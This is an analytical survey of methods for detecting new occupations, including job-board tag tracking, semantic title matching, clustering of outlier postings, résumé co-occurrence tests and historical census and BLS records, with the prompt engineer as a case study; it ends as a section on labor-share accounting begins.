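Job advertisements and résumés record new occupations sooner than any other source, because employers can advertise a new role on the day they need it and workers can list it soon afterwards, without waiting for a questionnaire or a committee. They are also the noisiest source, because anyone can invent a job title. Researchers have tried several ways of identifying the real new occupations, and all of them still need people to check the results.

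### Titles that are missing from a list

The simplest method is to keep a list of known job titles and examine any title that isn't on it. Beblavý and colleagues tested this for their Occupations Observatory, a pilot project meant to give policymakers and schools current information on new occupations. They used the occupation labels, or tags, with which many job boards sort vacancies and autocomplete searches, rather than the advertisements themselves. On June 30, 2015, they copied the tags of boards in their pilot countries. Each month for about half a year, they checked the boards again, saved any tag missing from their copy, and then added it to the copy so that it couldn't count as new twice.

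| Country | Tags at the start | New tags found | Judged to be possible new occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 369 | 91 | 11 |
| France | 1,087 | 32 | 11 |
| Slovakia | 468 | 30 | 16 |
| Poland | 795 | 15 | 7 |
| Spain | 233 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2,952 | 170 | 46 |

The precision was therefore 27 percent, and even that overstates the share of new occupations. The 46 include choreographer, geologist and typographer, which qualify for the Observatory only because it also accepts old occupations that have recently gained recognition.

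Belgium is missing from the table because its boards added 714 tags, more than four times as many as the other five countries together. Many were only keywords. The tag "hout", Dutch for wood, covered both machine operators in wood processing and people who sold wood products. The boards in Britain, Germany, Denmark, Italy and the Czech Republic added no tags, although the British one had the longest list, with 6,063. New jobs almost certainly appeared in Britain and Germany too in the months when Slovakia's count was 16, so the counts mostly reflect how each operator maintains its list.

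Most of the false alarms arise because boards often list only the tags that at least one current vacancy uses, so "soldier", "wig-maker" and "police officer" appeared to be new in Slovakia as soon as somebody advertised for one. The Slovak board also gave the researchers its record of additions, which lists about 10 new occupations a year from 2011 to 2014, half of them in information technology. A log of deliberate additions is a much cleaner source than monthly copies, and operators could publish one with little effort.

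Native speakers corrected the machine translations of the tags. For each remaining candidate, the researchers planned an "occupation card" listing its duties and requirements, similar vacancies in other countries, its popularity in web searches over time, and whether it appears in national and international classifications. One card covers the OSS/BSS specialist, who works on the operations and business support software of telecommunications companies. This checking was too much work to do for hundreds of tags a month. Beblavý and colleagues concluded that they had checked the job boards too often, and suggested checking them less often and also using the text of the vacancies.

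*Web-based methodology for monitoring new jobs. Updating the occupations observatory* (2018) updates the method, again using data from online job boards. Working from the titles of individual vacancies would make the results less dependent on how each board maintains its tags. But it would also bring in every wording that employers use, and the Belgian list already contained entries such as "security technician region Antwerp" and "automation engineer – fixed position". Even if automatic matching left only one title in 100 for a person to read, a collection of 100,000 titles would leave 1,000. Frequency helps to set priorities. The team behind ESCO, the European Union's classification of occupations and skills, treats titles that are common in outside data but missing from its own list as candidates for investigation.

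### Comparing titles by meaning

Exact matching can't identify new titles that only reword old ones. NEO, a tool from the University of Milano-Bicocca, is designed to solve this by comparing the meanings of titles. Giabelli, Malandri and colleagues (2020) developed it to suggest additions to ESCO, as part of an EU project that collects and classifies online vacancies in all member states.

Giabelli divides the process into three steps in *Integrating Word Embeddings and Taxonomy Learning for Enhanced Lexical Domain Modelling*. First, a program gives each word in the advertisements a vector, as Kim and colleagues did for job titles. Small changes in the settings can alter the vectors a lot, so the researchers compare several versions and keep the one whose distances best match ESCO's hierarchy. In a good version, two kinds of nurse should lie closer together than a nurse and a welder. Next,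 the tool suggests terms that ESCO lacks and estimates how well each one fits the nearest ESCO concept. Finally, users vote on the suggestions.

Giabelli, Malandri and colleagues (2021) tested NEO on more than 2 million British job advertisements from 2018 and report that a user study confirmed its usefulness. A user study can show that the suggestions help people who maintain a classification, but checking whether the suggested occupations lasted would require several years of later advertisements. Rating terms by their fit with existing concepts also probably favors new names for known work over roles unlike anything in ESCO, which could be the most important ones to find.

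The National Skills Commission's *Emerging occupations* (2023) describes an Australian government method that identifies emerging skills and then looks at how they change existing jobs. This method could find work like that of Base Power's electricians, whose job title has hardly changed, but someone must still decide how many new skills make a new job.

### Scoring the advertisements that fit nowhere

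Title lists and NEO both depend on an existing classification. *Noise is Signal*, by the independent researcher Shreyash Rawat, starts from the advertisements instead. Programs that group advertisements by meaning usually leave some out because too few others resemble them, and analysts discard these as noise. Rawat argues that new occupations first appear among them. In late 2022, for example, few advertisements resembled one for a prompt engineer because hardly any other employers were hiring for such work.

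The method works as follows.

1. *Collect.* Rawat gathered 84,988 different English-language postings from six recruitment platforms, covering the eight quarters from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2024.
2. *Cluster.* A language model turns each job description into a vector. The titles play no part in this step. A clustering program then searches each quarter separately for dense groups of at least 30 similar postings.
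3. *Keep the remainder.* In total, 12,347 postings, or about 15 percent, belonged to no cluster.
4. *Look for small groups.* Rawat ran the program again on the remainder with a minimum size of five, which produced 412 groups.
5. *Score.* Each group gets a score from 0 to 1 that combines six measures.
6. *Follow up.* A group counts as "emerged" if a later quarter contains a sufficiently similar cluster of at least 30 postings. This happened to 87 of the 412 groups, or 21 percent.

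The six measures are:

- cohesion, or how much the job descriptions in the group resemble each other;
- novelty, the share of postings that mention skills that are rare in O*NET;
- distinctiveness, the distance from the nearest established cluster;
- taxonomy gap, which is high if no O*NET occupation has a similar set of skills;
- growth in postings from one quarter to the next;
- agreement between platforms on the skills required.

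Growth and agreement between platforms contributed most to the predictions, and the taxonomy gap contributed least. Almost any technology role gets the maximum value on that last measure because O*NET puts so many in its residual category for computer occupations. Absence from the official list is therefore poor evidence that a technology role is new.

Given one group that formed a cluster within two quarters and one that didn't, the best version of the score ranks the first higher 83 percent of the time. A standard program for detecting emerging topics does so 64 percent of the time, and counting postings 51 percent, no better than chance. High-scoring groups took 1.4 quarters on average to become clusters, compared with 4.1 quarters for low-scoring ones.

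About 19 percent of the high-scoring groups never became clusters. Rawat sorts the failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Groups | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One employer's own title | 5 | "AI Solutions Architect" came almost entirely from one large cloud company |
| New words for existing work | 2 | Postings used the latest AI terms, but the duties were those of machine-learning engineers |
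| Short-lived gig work | 3 | "AI Content Moderator" rose quickly and collapsed within one or two quarters |

The first type is the most worrying because Rawat added the comparison between platforms partly to exclude it. But the five groups of this type scored 0.63 to 0.71 on platform agreement, about as high as genuine candidates, because a big employer advertises the same job on several platforms. Rawat now attaches a warning to any group dominated by a few employers.

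The "AI Tutor" group had a different kind of error, mixing teachers of schoolchildren with people who write prompts for language models. Its postings varied more in meaning than those of any other group with a similar score. Rawat found that high variation is a reliable sign of a false alarm.

### How far to trust the score

Rawat measured precision by having people judge 120 of the groups. They agreed that 77 percent of the groups scoring at least 0.75 were coherent emerging occupations. *Recall*, the share of real cases that the score flags, was 68 percent. These are good figures for an automatic method, but they depend on a loose test and a favorable sample.

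The threshold for emergence is low. Thirty postings with similar descriptions could come from a few companies, and they provide no information about training, a career path or how many people got jobs. The threshold also stayed at 30 while the sample grew, so it fell from 0.37 percent of the 8,114 postings in the first quarter to 0.20 percent of the 15,368 in the last. Postings rose by 41 percent in the final quarter because Rawat added platform coverage, so a group of 22 postings could have passed 30 without any rise in demand.

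The 87 groups represent fewer than 87 new occupations. The number of clusters rose only from 34 to 43 over the eight quarters. Some clusters may have disappeared in that time, but many of the 87 groups are probably the same role detected again in successive quarters, or small groups that ended up in the same cluster.

As a further check, Rawat traced three established roles back through the data. MLOps engineers keep machine-learning systems running, DevOps engineers manage the release and operation of software, and data engineers build the systems that supply data. All three scored above 0.75 two or three quarters before they formed clusters. But these occupations were not new in 2023. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* found every pair of DevOps terms linked in résumés from the second half of 2022, about a year before Rawat's postings formed a DevOps cluster. The check therefore shows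 when the sample had enough similar postings, which may be long after the occupation appeared. Data engineers scored above 0.75 in the first quarter, so the data can't show how long they had been detectable.

Four AI roles provide better evidence. In the third quarter of 2024, prompt engineers, AI safety researchers, foundation model engineers and agent systems engineers had the four highest scores, but ranked only between 42nd and 68th by number of postings. Rawat reports that all four had formed clusters by early 2025. But when they were scored, each already had between 63 and 118 postings, well over the minimum for a cluster, and "prompt engineer" was already a fairly well-known title. A harder test would be to publish the flagged groups now and see in a few years which have survived.

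Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are real, which Rawat lists as 21 percent. At that rate, 210 of 1,000 groups would be real, and with a recall of 68 percent, the score flags 143 of them. A precision of 77 percent then implies that it also flags about 43 of the other 790, a false-alarm rate of 5.4 percent.

Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 groups are real and that the score performs just as well on each kind of group. It would flag about 14 real ones and 5.4 percent of the other 980, or about 53. Only about one flagged group in five would be real. The same calculation for Rawat's other thresholds gives this result:

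| Minimum score | Recall (%) | Precision with 21% real (%) | Precision with 2% real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 88 | 61 | 11 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 69 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 68 | 77 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 51 | 82 | 26 |

A base rate of 2 percent is plausible for a national system, which would mostly cover occupations that change slowly. Rawat's data come from platforms that lean toward technology and span two years in which AI was changing technology jobs unusually fast. Even there, the net gain of nine clusters is about 2 percent of the 412 groups, though this comparison is rough because the 412 include repeats.

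Raising the threshold helps little and misses half of the real occupations. A second check on the flagged groups would help far more. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would raise precision from 20 percent to about 76 percent, though the two checks together would find only 46 percent of the real occupations. High-scoring groups became clusters after about four months, so an agency could also watch the candidates for two more quarters and still be ahead of official sources, which take years.

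### Whether the workers form a group

Résumés are a natural second check because they show how people who have done the work describe it. In *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, David Nordfors defines an occupation as a shared vocabulary and a group of practitioners that reinforce each other. Web developers, for example, tend to know the same tools, and people who know those tools tend to have similar backgrounds.

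Nordfors had 8.2 million U.S. résumés written between August 2022 and January 2026 with résumé-building tools from BOLD, his employer. For the main tests, he kept only résumés that contain at least one of 34 technology keywords and drew 15,000 of them for each half-year, plus smaller monthly samples to date the changes. He then applied three tests to a list of 364 technology terms.

The vocabulary test checks whether terms belong together. A program counts how often each pair of terms appears on the same résumé, then shuffles the terms among the résumés 200 times. Two terms are linked if they appear together more often than the shuffling would produce. In late 2025, 86 percent of pairs of AI terms were linked (199 of 231), compared with 41 percent of all pairs of technology terms. The ratio of these percentages is about 2.1, where 1 would mean that AI terms are no more connected than technology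 terms in general.

The group test does the same for people by measuring whether résumés that use the vocabulary resemble each other, across all 364 terms, more than résumés in general do. The removal test then deletes the vocabulary and repeats the group test. If the résumés still resemble each other, the people who wrote them have more in common than that vocabulary.

Nordfors first tried the method on two familiar jobs. Web development passed both tests, scoring 2.21 for vocabulary and 1.12 for group. Data engineering failed at the first step because its terms never separated from those of business analytics. This conflicts with Rawat's use of data engineers as one of the three roles that confirm the score. Either data engineering is only a popular title, or Nordfors's test is too strict. O*NET divides the title among three occupations, which favors the first explanation.

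For AI, the results changed over time:

| Half-year | AI vocabulary | Everyone who mentions AI, after removal | Specialists, after removal | Number of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, second | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.76 | 229 |
| 2023, first | 1.05 | 1.04 | 2.31 | 280 |
| 2023, second | 1.36 | 0.89 | 1.74 | 494 |
| 2024, first | 2.07 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 691 |
| 2024, second | 2.08 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 847 |
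| 2025, first | 2.14 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1,176 |
| 2025, second | 2.08 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1,686 |

The AI vocabulary formed very quickly, but the people who mentioned AI became less alike. The number of linked pairs of AI terms rose from 39 to 89 between December 2023 and January 2024, about 14 months after the release of ChatGPT. In late 2022, people who mentioned AI still resembled each other after Nordfors deleted the AI terms, probably because most had a background in machine learning or data science. By mid-2023 that similarity had disappeared, as business analysts, project managers and marketers began to mention AI too.

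Specialists, whom Nordfors identifies by technical terms such as "llm" and "langchain", stayed distinct for longer. They were most similar to one another in early 2023, when the sample included 280 of them. By late 2025 the sample included six times as many, and they had no more in common with one another than other technology workers did.

Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations and hasn't become an occupation of its own. That would be a reason for colleges to add AI to existing courses rather than create a separate degree for AI practitioners. The evidence that AI is spreading is strong, but the conclusion that no new occupation has formed is weaker for several reasons.

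One reason is that the group test is often inconclusive. Of the seven groups that Nordfors tested in late 2025, only web developers clearly passed. The results for DevOps engineers and two kinds of cloud engineer were unclear, though employers hire all of them. The removal test is also hard to interpret. In his theory, Nordfors treats a group's dissolving after the removal as the sign of an occupation, because the vocabulary was holding the group together, but in his step-by-step instructions he treats its survival as the sign. He reports the removal test only for AI, so readers can't see how web developers would have done.

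An occupation might also look scattered because it is young. Bioinformatics recruited both programmers and biologists, whose résumés presumably had little in common at first. Web development was already mature when the résumé data begin, so Nordfors couldn't observe it at the stage AI work has now reached.

Finally, the test is for a single occupation covering all AI workers, while Rawat's groups are much narrower. Agent systems engineers could become an occupation even as AI specialists in general grow more diverse, and a sample of 15,000 résumés may contain too few of these engineers to show it. Nordfors acknowledges that the 364 terms also leave out AI work in particular fields, such as radiology.

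His position at BOLD also calls for some caution. The company doesn't obviously benefit from the conclusion about AI, but it does benefit from a result that makes its résumés look like a good monitoring tool. BOLD owns the data, and only researchers it approves can repeat the analysis. That matters most for the jump in January 2024, because one month is abrupt for a change in how thousands of people work. A change in who used the platform, or in how people wrote their résumés, could produce a similar jump. Another company's résumés from the same months would be a good check.

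Nordfors suggests that an official "AI Engineer" category could give practitioners a shared identity, since the vocabulary already exists. That is possible, but it would make tests for early detection harder to judge. If agencies create a category because a test identified the occupation, the category's later growth no longer shows that the test was right.

### Why LinkedIn counts so many new AI jobs

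LinkedIn's figures seem to contradict Nordfors. As *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* notes, LinkedIn ranked "AI Engineer" the fastest-growing U.S. job title in 2025, and a 2026 report by the World Economic Forum and LinkedIn put the number of new AI-related jobs at 1.3 million.

Both can be right, because LinkedIn counts titles and Nordfors tests whether people have similar skills. A software developer whose title changes to "AI engineer" in the same job adds one to LinkedIn's count, but their résumé may otherwise change by only a few lines. Conversely, a data engineer who now builds systems around language models may keep the title "senior data engineer" and never appear among the AI titles.

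A ranking by percentage growth shows little about size. A title that goes from 1,000 holders to 3,000 ranks above one that goes from 100,000 to 150,000, although the second has added 25 times as many people. The ranking is useful for finding titles to investigate. The figure of 1.3 million is more informative about scale, but it can't be read as the number of people in new occupations unless somebody separates new work from renamed work.

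Estimates of AI jobs also depend on what counts as one. Rawat cites the OECD as saying that AI-related skills appear in one in three vacancies, while Nordfors cites its finding that only about 1 percent of workers need specialist AI skills. Vacancies and workers aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference between using AI in some way and building it. Lightcast, a company that analyzes job advertisements, found that 51 percent of postings that ask for AI skills are outside information technology, which fits Nordfors's account of AI spreading across occupations.

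### Who is missing, and which advertisements lead to jobs

Methods that use these sources can find only work that people describe online. *Adaptively selecting occupations to detect skill shortages from online job ads* (2019) estimates that about 60 percent of Australian job advertisements are posted online. The share is probably higher now, but the advertisements that aren't online won't be a random selection. Rawat notes that online platforms overrepresent knowledge workers, medium and large employers, and technology companies. Whole sectors can be almost absent, as farm work is from the Chinese archive.

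This is a serious limitation because much of the new work in the United States, above all in health services, has little to do with technology. Self-employed workers, such as doulas with their own clients, don't post vacancies and may not need résumés. Monitoring based on Rawat's platforms would have found prompt engineers within months but might have missed doulas for decades.

Résumés have a different bias. BOLD's tools serve job seekers across many occupations, while LinkedIn's users, according to Nordfors, tend to be higher-paid professionals. In both cases, people choose when to update their history and how to describe it. Someone content in a new role may not revise a résumé for years, so the most stable new jobs may be recorded later.

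Repeated advertisements inflate the counts. An employer may post the same vacancy on several boards or renew it every month until somebody accepts. Rawat removes postings with nearly identical texts, but this can miss duplicates that the employer has rewritten or a recruitment agency has worded differently. Counting the different employers that use a title is much safer than counting advertisements, and would also have exposed "AI Solutions Architect" at once.

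Even a unique advertisement doesn't mean that anybody got the job. The employer may withdraw it, fail to find a suitable person, or hire someone under an older title. Advertisements also measure hiring rather than employment, so an occupation with high turnover looks larger than one of the same size in which people stay. Jobs in new occupations can be hard to fill because few people have the skills at first. Hard-to-fill jobs are advertised for longer and may be counted in several quarters. To separate a shortage from ordinary growth, the Australian study combines the number of advertisements with pay, the education and experience that employers ask for, and how predictable the postings are.

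Fashions in wording affect both job advertisements and résumés. When Nordfors removed the word "ai" and sorted the remaining terms more finely, "chatgpt" was no longer grouped with the AI vocabulary but with words such as "engagement", "initiatives" and "spearheaded". Managers seem to use it to describe achievements, while engineers name specific tools. Deleting seven general words, including "ai" and "chatgpt", removed all the apparent similarity among people who mention AI, whereas deleting 15 technical terms made no difference. A search for new occupations should therefore give little weight to words that everybody has started using, and look for several employers and several workers who independently describe the same specific duties.

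## Whether past occupations were visible before they became common

It is too early to tell whether the roles that Rawat's program flagged in 2024 will last. Older occupations make a better test because we know how they turned out. Researchers can search books, newspapers and surveys from the time to find when each occupation first appeared, and count the candidates that looked equally promising but never became common.

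### New titles in books

In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, on job titles that the Census Bureau added to its index between 1940 and 2018. They used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears each year in a large collection of digitized books. Publishers print far more today than in 1940, so the researchers divided each job title's count by the number of phrases of the same length in that year's books.

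The median title added in each decade entered the index roughly in the decade when its use in books peaked or in the decade before. This pattern held for blue-collar, professional, personal service and business service jobs.

The test results suggest that the index places new titles in about the right period, which is what historians need. They are weaker evidence that the index detects new occupations early, because the test measures how close a title was to its peak when it entered the index, not how long people had been using it. A title that first appeared in print in 1950 and peaked in 1985 could pass the test by entering the index in 1978, 28 years after it first appeared.

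How often books mention a job is also a poor measure of how many people do it. Books probably mention hypnotherapists and acrobatic dancers more often than their numbers justify, and seldom mention medical billers. A job can become too ordinary to write about while employers are still hiring more people to do it. The researchers also left out titles they couldn't match to the books, and these may be the least glamorous ones. The counts stop in 2018, so any title whose use was still growing then appears to peak in that year.

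### Five occupations from first sign to first count

Individual histories show the gaps between sources more clearly than a median does. The table covers four titles from the census index, plus web developers, whose record is the most complete.

| Occupation | Early sign | Census title index | SOC code | First separate BLS count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane designer | 1910: the Wright brothers report "Inventor, aeroplane" in the census | 1950 | None; closest is aerospace engineers | None |
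| Artificial intelligence specialist | 1956: the research field gets its name | 2000 | None | None |
| Wind turbine technician | 1980s: California has large wind farms | 2010 | 2010 | Probably 2012 |
| Cybersecurity analyst | 1998: "data security engineer" appears in Minnesota's employer survey | 2018 | 2010, as information security analyst | Probably 2012 |
| Web developer | 1996: employers report "web masters" to BLS | 2000, as web designer | 2010 | 2012 |

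The occupations in the table can't be ranked by recording lag because their early signs are different kinds of event. The table also has no column for first job advertisements, because nobody seems to have published those dates for the first four titles.

According to Crosby, employers began to need people to manage websites in the early 1990s. BLS learned of webmasters from its 1996 employer survey, and OMB approved a code for web developers in the 2010 revision. *DOL Tracking New Occupations*, a note from the Connecticut business association CBIA, reports that BLS first counted web developers separately in May 2012, when there were 102,940. They were one of 24 occupations that BLS began to track that year. The codes for wind turbine technicians and information security analysts also come from the 2010 revision, so their first counts probably date from 2012 too.

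BLS knew about webmasters 16 years before it could estimate the number of web developers. The first full estimate for data scientists came 13 years after people adopted the title. In both cases, most of the delay came after people had noticed the occupation, when it still needed a code and then a full set of survey rounds.

A title's vintage can be misleading. "Cybersecurity analyst" entered the index only in 2018, but the SOC had included information security analysts since 2010, and in 2002 Crosby had already described computer security as an emerging specialty with its own credentials and degrees. The 2018 entry probably reflects a new name more than new work, and Autor and colleagues could arguably have excluded it under the rule they applied to "software applications developer".

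The artificial intelligence specialist had the opposite problem, since the title was added to the index but never got its own occupation code. Crosby found that it and "information technology specialist" were the only titles the Bureau added to its group for other computer specialists between 1990 and 2000. She took this as a sign that coders fit answers into existing occupations whenever they can. Anyone watching that group during the 1990s would have seen little sign of change in computing.

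The earliest sign in the table is for airplane designers, but it is the least useful as a model for detection. Historians know what the Wright brothers told the census because the brothers became famous. In 1910 nobody could have distinguished their answer from those of inventors whose machines never flew.

### When titles appear in newspapers and when they vanish

Old job advertisements are a less selective source than records of famous people. *The changing nature of work in the US*, by Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, describes a collection of about 8.7 million advertisements that The Boston Globe, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal printed between 1940 and 2000. *Firm Technology Upgrading Through Emerging Work* (Atalay and Sarada, 2020) uses a version with 9.26 million advertisements to date when individual job titles appeared and disappeared.

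A job title's entry is the year by which 1 percent of its advertisements had appeared, and its exit is the year by which 99 percent had, with an adjustment for the number of advertisements each year. These cutoffs are used because a single stray advertisement could distort a first or last date. Comptometer operators, who worked a type of mechanical calculator, entered in 1941 and left in 1974. The exit date is believable because electronic calculators were replacing the machine at that time. The entry date mostly reflects when the collection begins, because offices had used comptometers since the 1880s.

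The census title index can't show when job titles fell out of use. In the newspapers, nearly 40 percent of the titles that were the most common in their occupation in the 1950s had disappeared by the 1990s, including linotype operator and office boy.

Atalay and Sarada also matched job titles from newspapers to Lin's lists of new work. They found 172 titles that first appeared in the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, 117 from the 1991 edition, and 161 from the 2000 census index. The three groups appeared in newspapers in the same order as in the official lists, which supports both records. But the 1991 group appeared in newspapers only 4.8 years after the 1977 group on average, although the editions are 14 years apart.

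Some job titles had therefore circulated for decades before an official list included them. Assistant buyer, general superintendent and portrait photographer all first appeared in the 2000 census index, yet a tenth of the newspaper advertisements for them had appeared before 1965. Portrait photography, at least, is better described as existing work that Lin's method mistakenly counted as new than as new work recorded more than 35 years late.

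New occupations did not always appear in newspaper advertisements first. Most of those for web developers, web designers and webmasters appeared after 1998, but employers had described webmasters to BLS in 1996. An employer can have a webmaster on staff, perhaps someone who moved from another job, before it needs to advertise for one.

In the newspaper study, younger firms and firms that spent more on research and development relative to sales advertised for newer titles. Pikulinski found something similar in BLS's 2001 employer survey, where most new and emerging occupations were in firms with fewer than 100 employees. A monitoring system that relies on large employers will probably detect new work late.

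These advertisements come from newspapers in two big cities and overrepresent managerial, financial and administrative jobs. Atalay and Sarada also kept only the 5.21 million advertisements whose job titles appeared at least 20 times. This cutoff is a sensible way to remove errors and odd titles, but it also removes every title that employers tried a few times and dropped.

### Scoring a forecast from 1996

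Testing foresight requires a list of emerging occupations written before anyone knew which would become common. BLS wrote several in the 1990s and early 2000s, and enough time has passed to evaluate them.

BLS drew its lists of emerging occupations from its employer survey, which gave each employer the occupations common in its industry and asked how many people worked in each. Establishments with more than 50 employees put anyone who didn't fit into "all other" categories. At the end of the form, BLS asked them to name and describe any of these jobs they considered numerically important or emerging because of technology. Smaller establishments reported the employees who fit no category. BLS analysts looked for recurring descriptions and decided which were emerging occupations.

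The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New Occupations Emerging Across Industry Lines* (1998) names 15 jobs from the 1996 survey. Comparing them with later editions of the SOC gives a rough score:

| What happened to the job | Jobs on the 1996 list |
|---|---|
| Own code in the 2000 SOC | Convention managers, environmental engineers, computer managers, desktop publishing specialists |
| Own code in the 2010 SOC | Webmasters, consumer credit counselors |
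| Own code in the 2018 SOC | Bus aides, development directors |
| Code shared with secretaries | Administrative assistants |
| No code | Bankruptcy specialists, credentialers, quality assurance directors, resettlement coordinators, utilization review coordinators, volunteer coordinators |

The computer managers of 1996 correspond to today's network and computer systems administrators because they ran their employers' networks. Bus aides correspond to school bus monitors, and development directors, who raise money for charities, correspond to fundraising managers. Another scorer might reject one or two of these matches.

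Eight of the 15 jobs got a code, a precision of 53 percent. That figure somewhat overstates how well the survey predicted new codes, because agencies were already preparing the 2000 SOC when BLS published the list. Without the four jobs that got their codes in that edition, four of the remaining 11 got one, or 36 percent. But some codes took a long time to appear, so an analyst who scored the list in 2005 would have counted bus aides and webmasters as failures.

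An occupation can shrink after it gets its own code. Desktop publishers got theirs in 2000, when there were tens of thousands of them. Only a few thousand remain, because software let other office workers do the layout themselves. The survey correctly identified a new occupation, but a student who trained for it in 1998 might have regretted the choice.

Administrative assistant was the least new job on the list, yet employers reported it in eight industry divisions, more than any other job, while webmasters appeared in four. The assistants' duties had changed, but the title was widespread in large part because employers across industries had renamed an existing job. A title that spreads across many industries at once may therefore be a weaker candidate for a new occupation than one that grows quickly in a few.

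In *Grab Bag* (2000), published in Occupational Outlook Quarterly, BLS told job seekers that economists could not know exactly how large these occupations were or how fast they were growing, but that identifying them was a step toward collecting statistics. Without size estimates, though, a college could not tell whether to train webmasters or resettlement coordinators.

The list also missed a lot. CBIA names the five largest occupations that BLS began to count in 2012, each with more than 100,000 workers: computer network support specialists, network architects, nurse practitioners, web developers and phlebotomists, who draw blood. Only web developers have a clear counterpart on the 1996 list, although computer managers overlap with the two network occupations. Nurse practitioners are an especially striking omission because newspapers already carried job ads for them in the 1990s. Employers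 may not have thought of them as emerging, or may have reported them as registered nurses.

Later rounds have a similar mixture. The 2001 survey picked up genetic counselors before the census title index listed them and nine years before they got an SOC code. Pikulinski lists them near psychic counselors, matchmakers and "cheer workers", who keep elderly and disabled people company. He also compared new internet jobs to those the automobile created, and noted that the car industry was still producing new occupations after more than 100 years. If AI follows that pattern, a survey run only in the first few years would miss most of the new jobs.

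BLS reported that in its 2000 survey, services accounted for about 38 percent of employment and about 41 percent of new and emerging occupations, so new occupations were spread across the economy roughly in proportion to employment. The emerging jobs in services included bereavement counselors and conflict of interest specialists, which a search limited to technology companies would have been unlikely to find.

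### The prompt engineer

Many candidate occupations fail because everybody can learn the skill that seemed to define them. Crosby warned in 2002 that occupations built around a new technology can become obsolete as other workers learn to use it. This seems to have happened within about two years to prompt engineers, who write and refine instructions for language models.

Stetskov (2026) writes in *Nobody Remembers the Last Future* that Anthropic advertised for a prompt engineer in early 2023 with pay of up to $335,000. People Matters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that searches for the role on the job site Indeed rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then later fell to between 20 and 30 per million.

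Other indicators were still rising after that peak. The Star's *A year after ChatGPT, everybody still wants prompt engineers* (2023) cited a sharp rise in Google searches and more LinkedIn members listing the skill, and concluded that prompt engineering had staying power. This was reasonable as a claim about the skill, but people who list it may be marketers or programmers, and their profiles don't show whether anyone hires for the title.

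Employers rarely advertised for prompt engineers on LinkedIn in April 2025. Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, collected postings from 60 countries on April 7 for that job and four established ones: data scientist, data engineer, data analyst and machine learning engineer. After they removed duplicates, 72 of the 20,662 postings were for prompt engineers, about one in 290.

Employers in the 72 postings nevertheless emphasized a mix of AI knowledge, communication, prompt design and creative problem-solving that differed significantly from the skills sought in the other four roles. Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering is a distinct skill useful in many professions rather than a separate profession. Fore (2025) reports in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* that Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, reached the same view. TechSpot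 quotes her as saying that employers usually fold the work into roles such as machine learning engineer.

Vu and Oppenlaender also argue that their snapshot probably caught the role near its height, because AI agents that can write their own prompts became common only in late 2025. That is doubtful, since searches for the job had peaked two years earlier. Their claim that later snapshots can test whether the share has declined is sounder. Their search required the exact words "prompt engineer" in the title, so it missed anyone who did the same work under another title.

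This evidence conflicts with the findings of Rawat, who counted prompt engineers as a success at about the same time. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the disagreement is about how many jobs make an occupation, and 72 similar postings are more than twice what Rawat requires for a cluster.

A false alarm of this kind can lead people to train for jobs that are scarce. According to Stetskov, more than 740,000 people have enrolled in Vanderbilt University's online course in prompt engineering. Many probably wanted the skill for the job they already had, and the course may have been worthwhile for them. Those who hoped to be hired as prompt engineers were competing for very few positions.

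"AI engineer" is a current candidate for a new occupation. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* reports that it topped LinkedIn's 2026 list of fast-growing jobs. Vu and Oppenlaender left the title out of their comparison because an earlier study of 367 Dutch advertisements had found employers using it for three different kinds of job. It has many more openings than "prompt engineer" ever had, so it is less likely to disappear, but it could still turn out to be a label for several old occupations.

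### The failures that nobody recorded

The prompt engineer's history is easy to reconstruct because the role was famous, but most job titles that fail leave little trace. This distorts nearly all the evidence about early detection. Researchers usually start with occupations that succeeded and look back for early signs, which they nearly always find because every occupation began with a few people doing the work. The error of judging a method only by the cases that lasted is called *survivorship bias*.

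The 1996 survey shows how large the effect can be. It listed all eight jobs that later got codes, but about half of the jobs it listed never did. Only the second figure reflects the position of an official who has to choose which jobs on a list to support.

The book test has the same weakness because it covers only titles that had already passed the Census Bureau's review. Crosby notes that the Bureau adds only a few of the many new titles. A title that coders saw a dozen times before it disappeared isn't in the sample. The test therefore supports the dates of successful titles but doesn't show how often titles with the same early pattern failed. The newspaper study's 20-advertisement minimum similarly excludes failures.

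Selection can also make detection look worse than it is. If managers rejected a title in one decade and accepted it in the next, it will appear to have a long recording lag, even though coders noticed it early and correctly judged that it was still rare. Sommeliers may be an example.

Studies of job titles also miss new work that became common without getting its own title. Smartphone programming employed many people but remained part of software development in the SOC. Base Power's electricians may become the normal kind of electrician without any change to their job title.

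The best correction is to list candidate occupations at one date and follow all of them, which is now possible with the BLS surveys. The candidates that Beblavý and colleagues found on job boards in 2015 are also old enough to check this way, as are the lists that Texas and Minnesota compiled around 2000. The Texas list includes "videoserver technician" and "direct broadcast satellite services technician", both named after a particular technology, as "comptometer operator" was.

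The Census Bureau may have better evidence in internal records like those Lin used for the 2000 index. If the Bureau also kept a record of the titles its managers rejected and how many times coders had seen each one, researchers could compare the early histories of titles that lasted with those of titles that didn't.

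## Whether AI is creating tasks or only removing them

A complete list of new occupations would still not show whether AI creates as much work for people as it removes. That requires comparing gains with losses, which official statistics record very unevenly. Economists have tried to estimate the balance from labor's share of income, from surveys of employers and workers, and from employment trends in the occupations where AI can do the most. Some of these measures cannot detect new tasks.

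### Inferring new tasks from labor's share of income

The most widely used accounting comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*. They start with the total amount that employers spend on labor, which they call labor demand, and split its growth into five parts:

growth in labor demand = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

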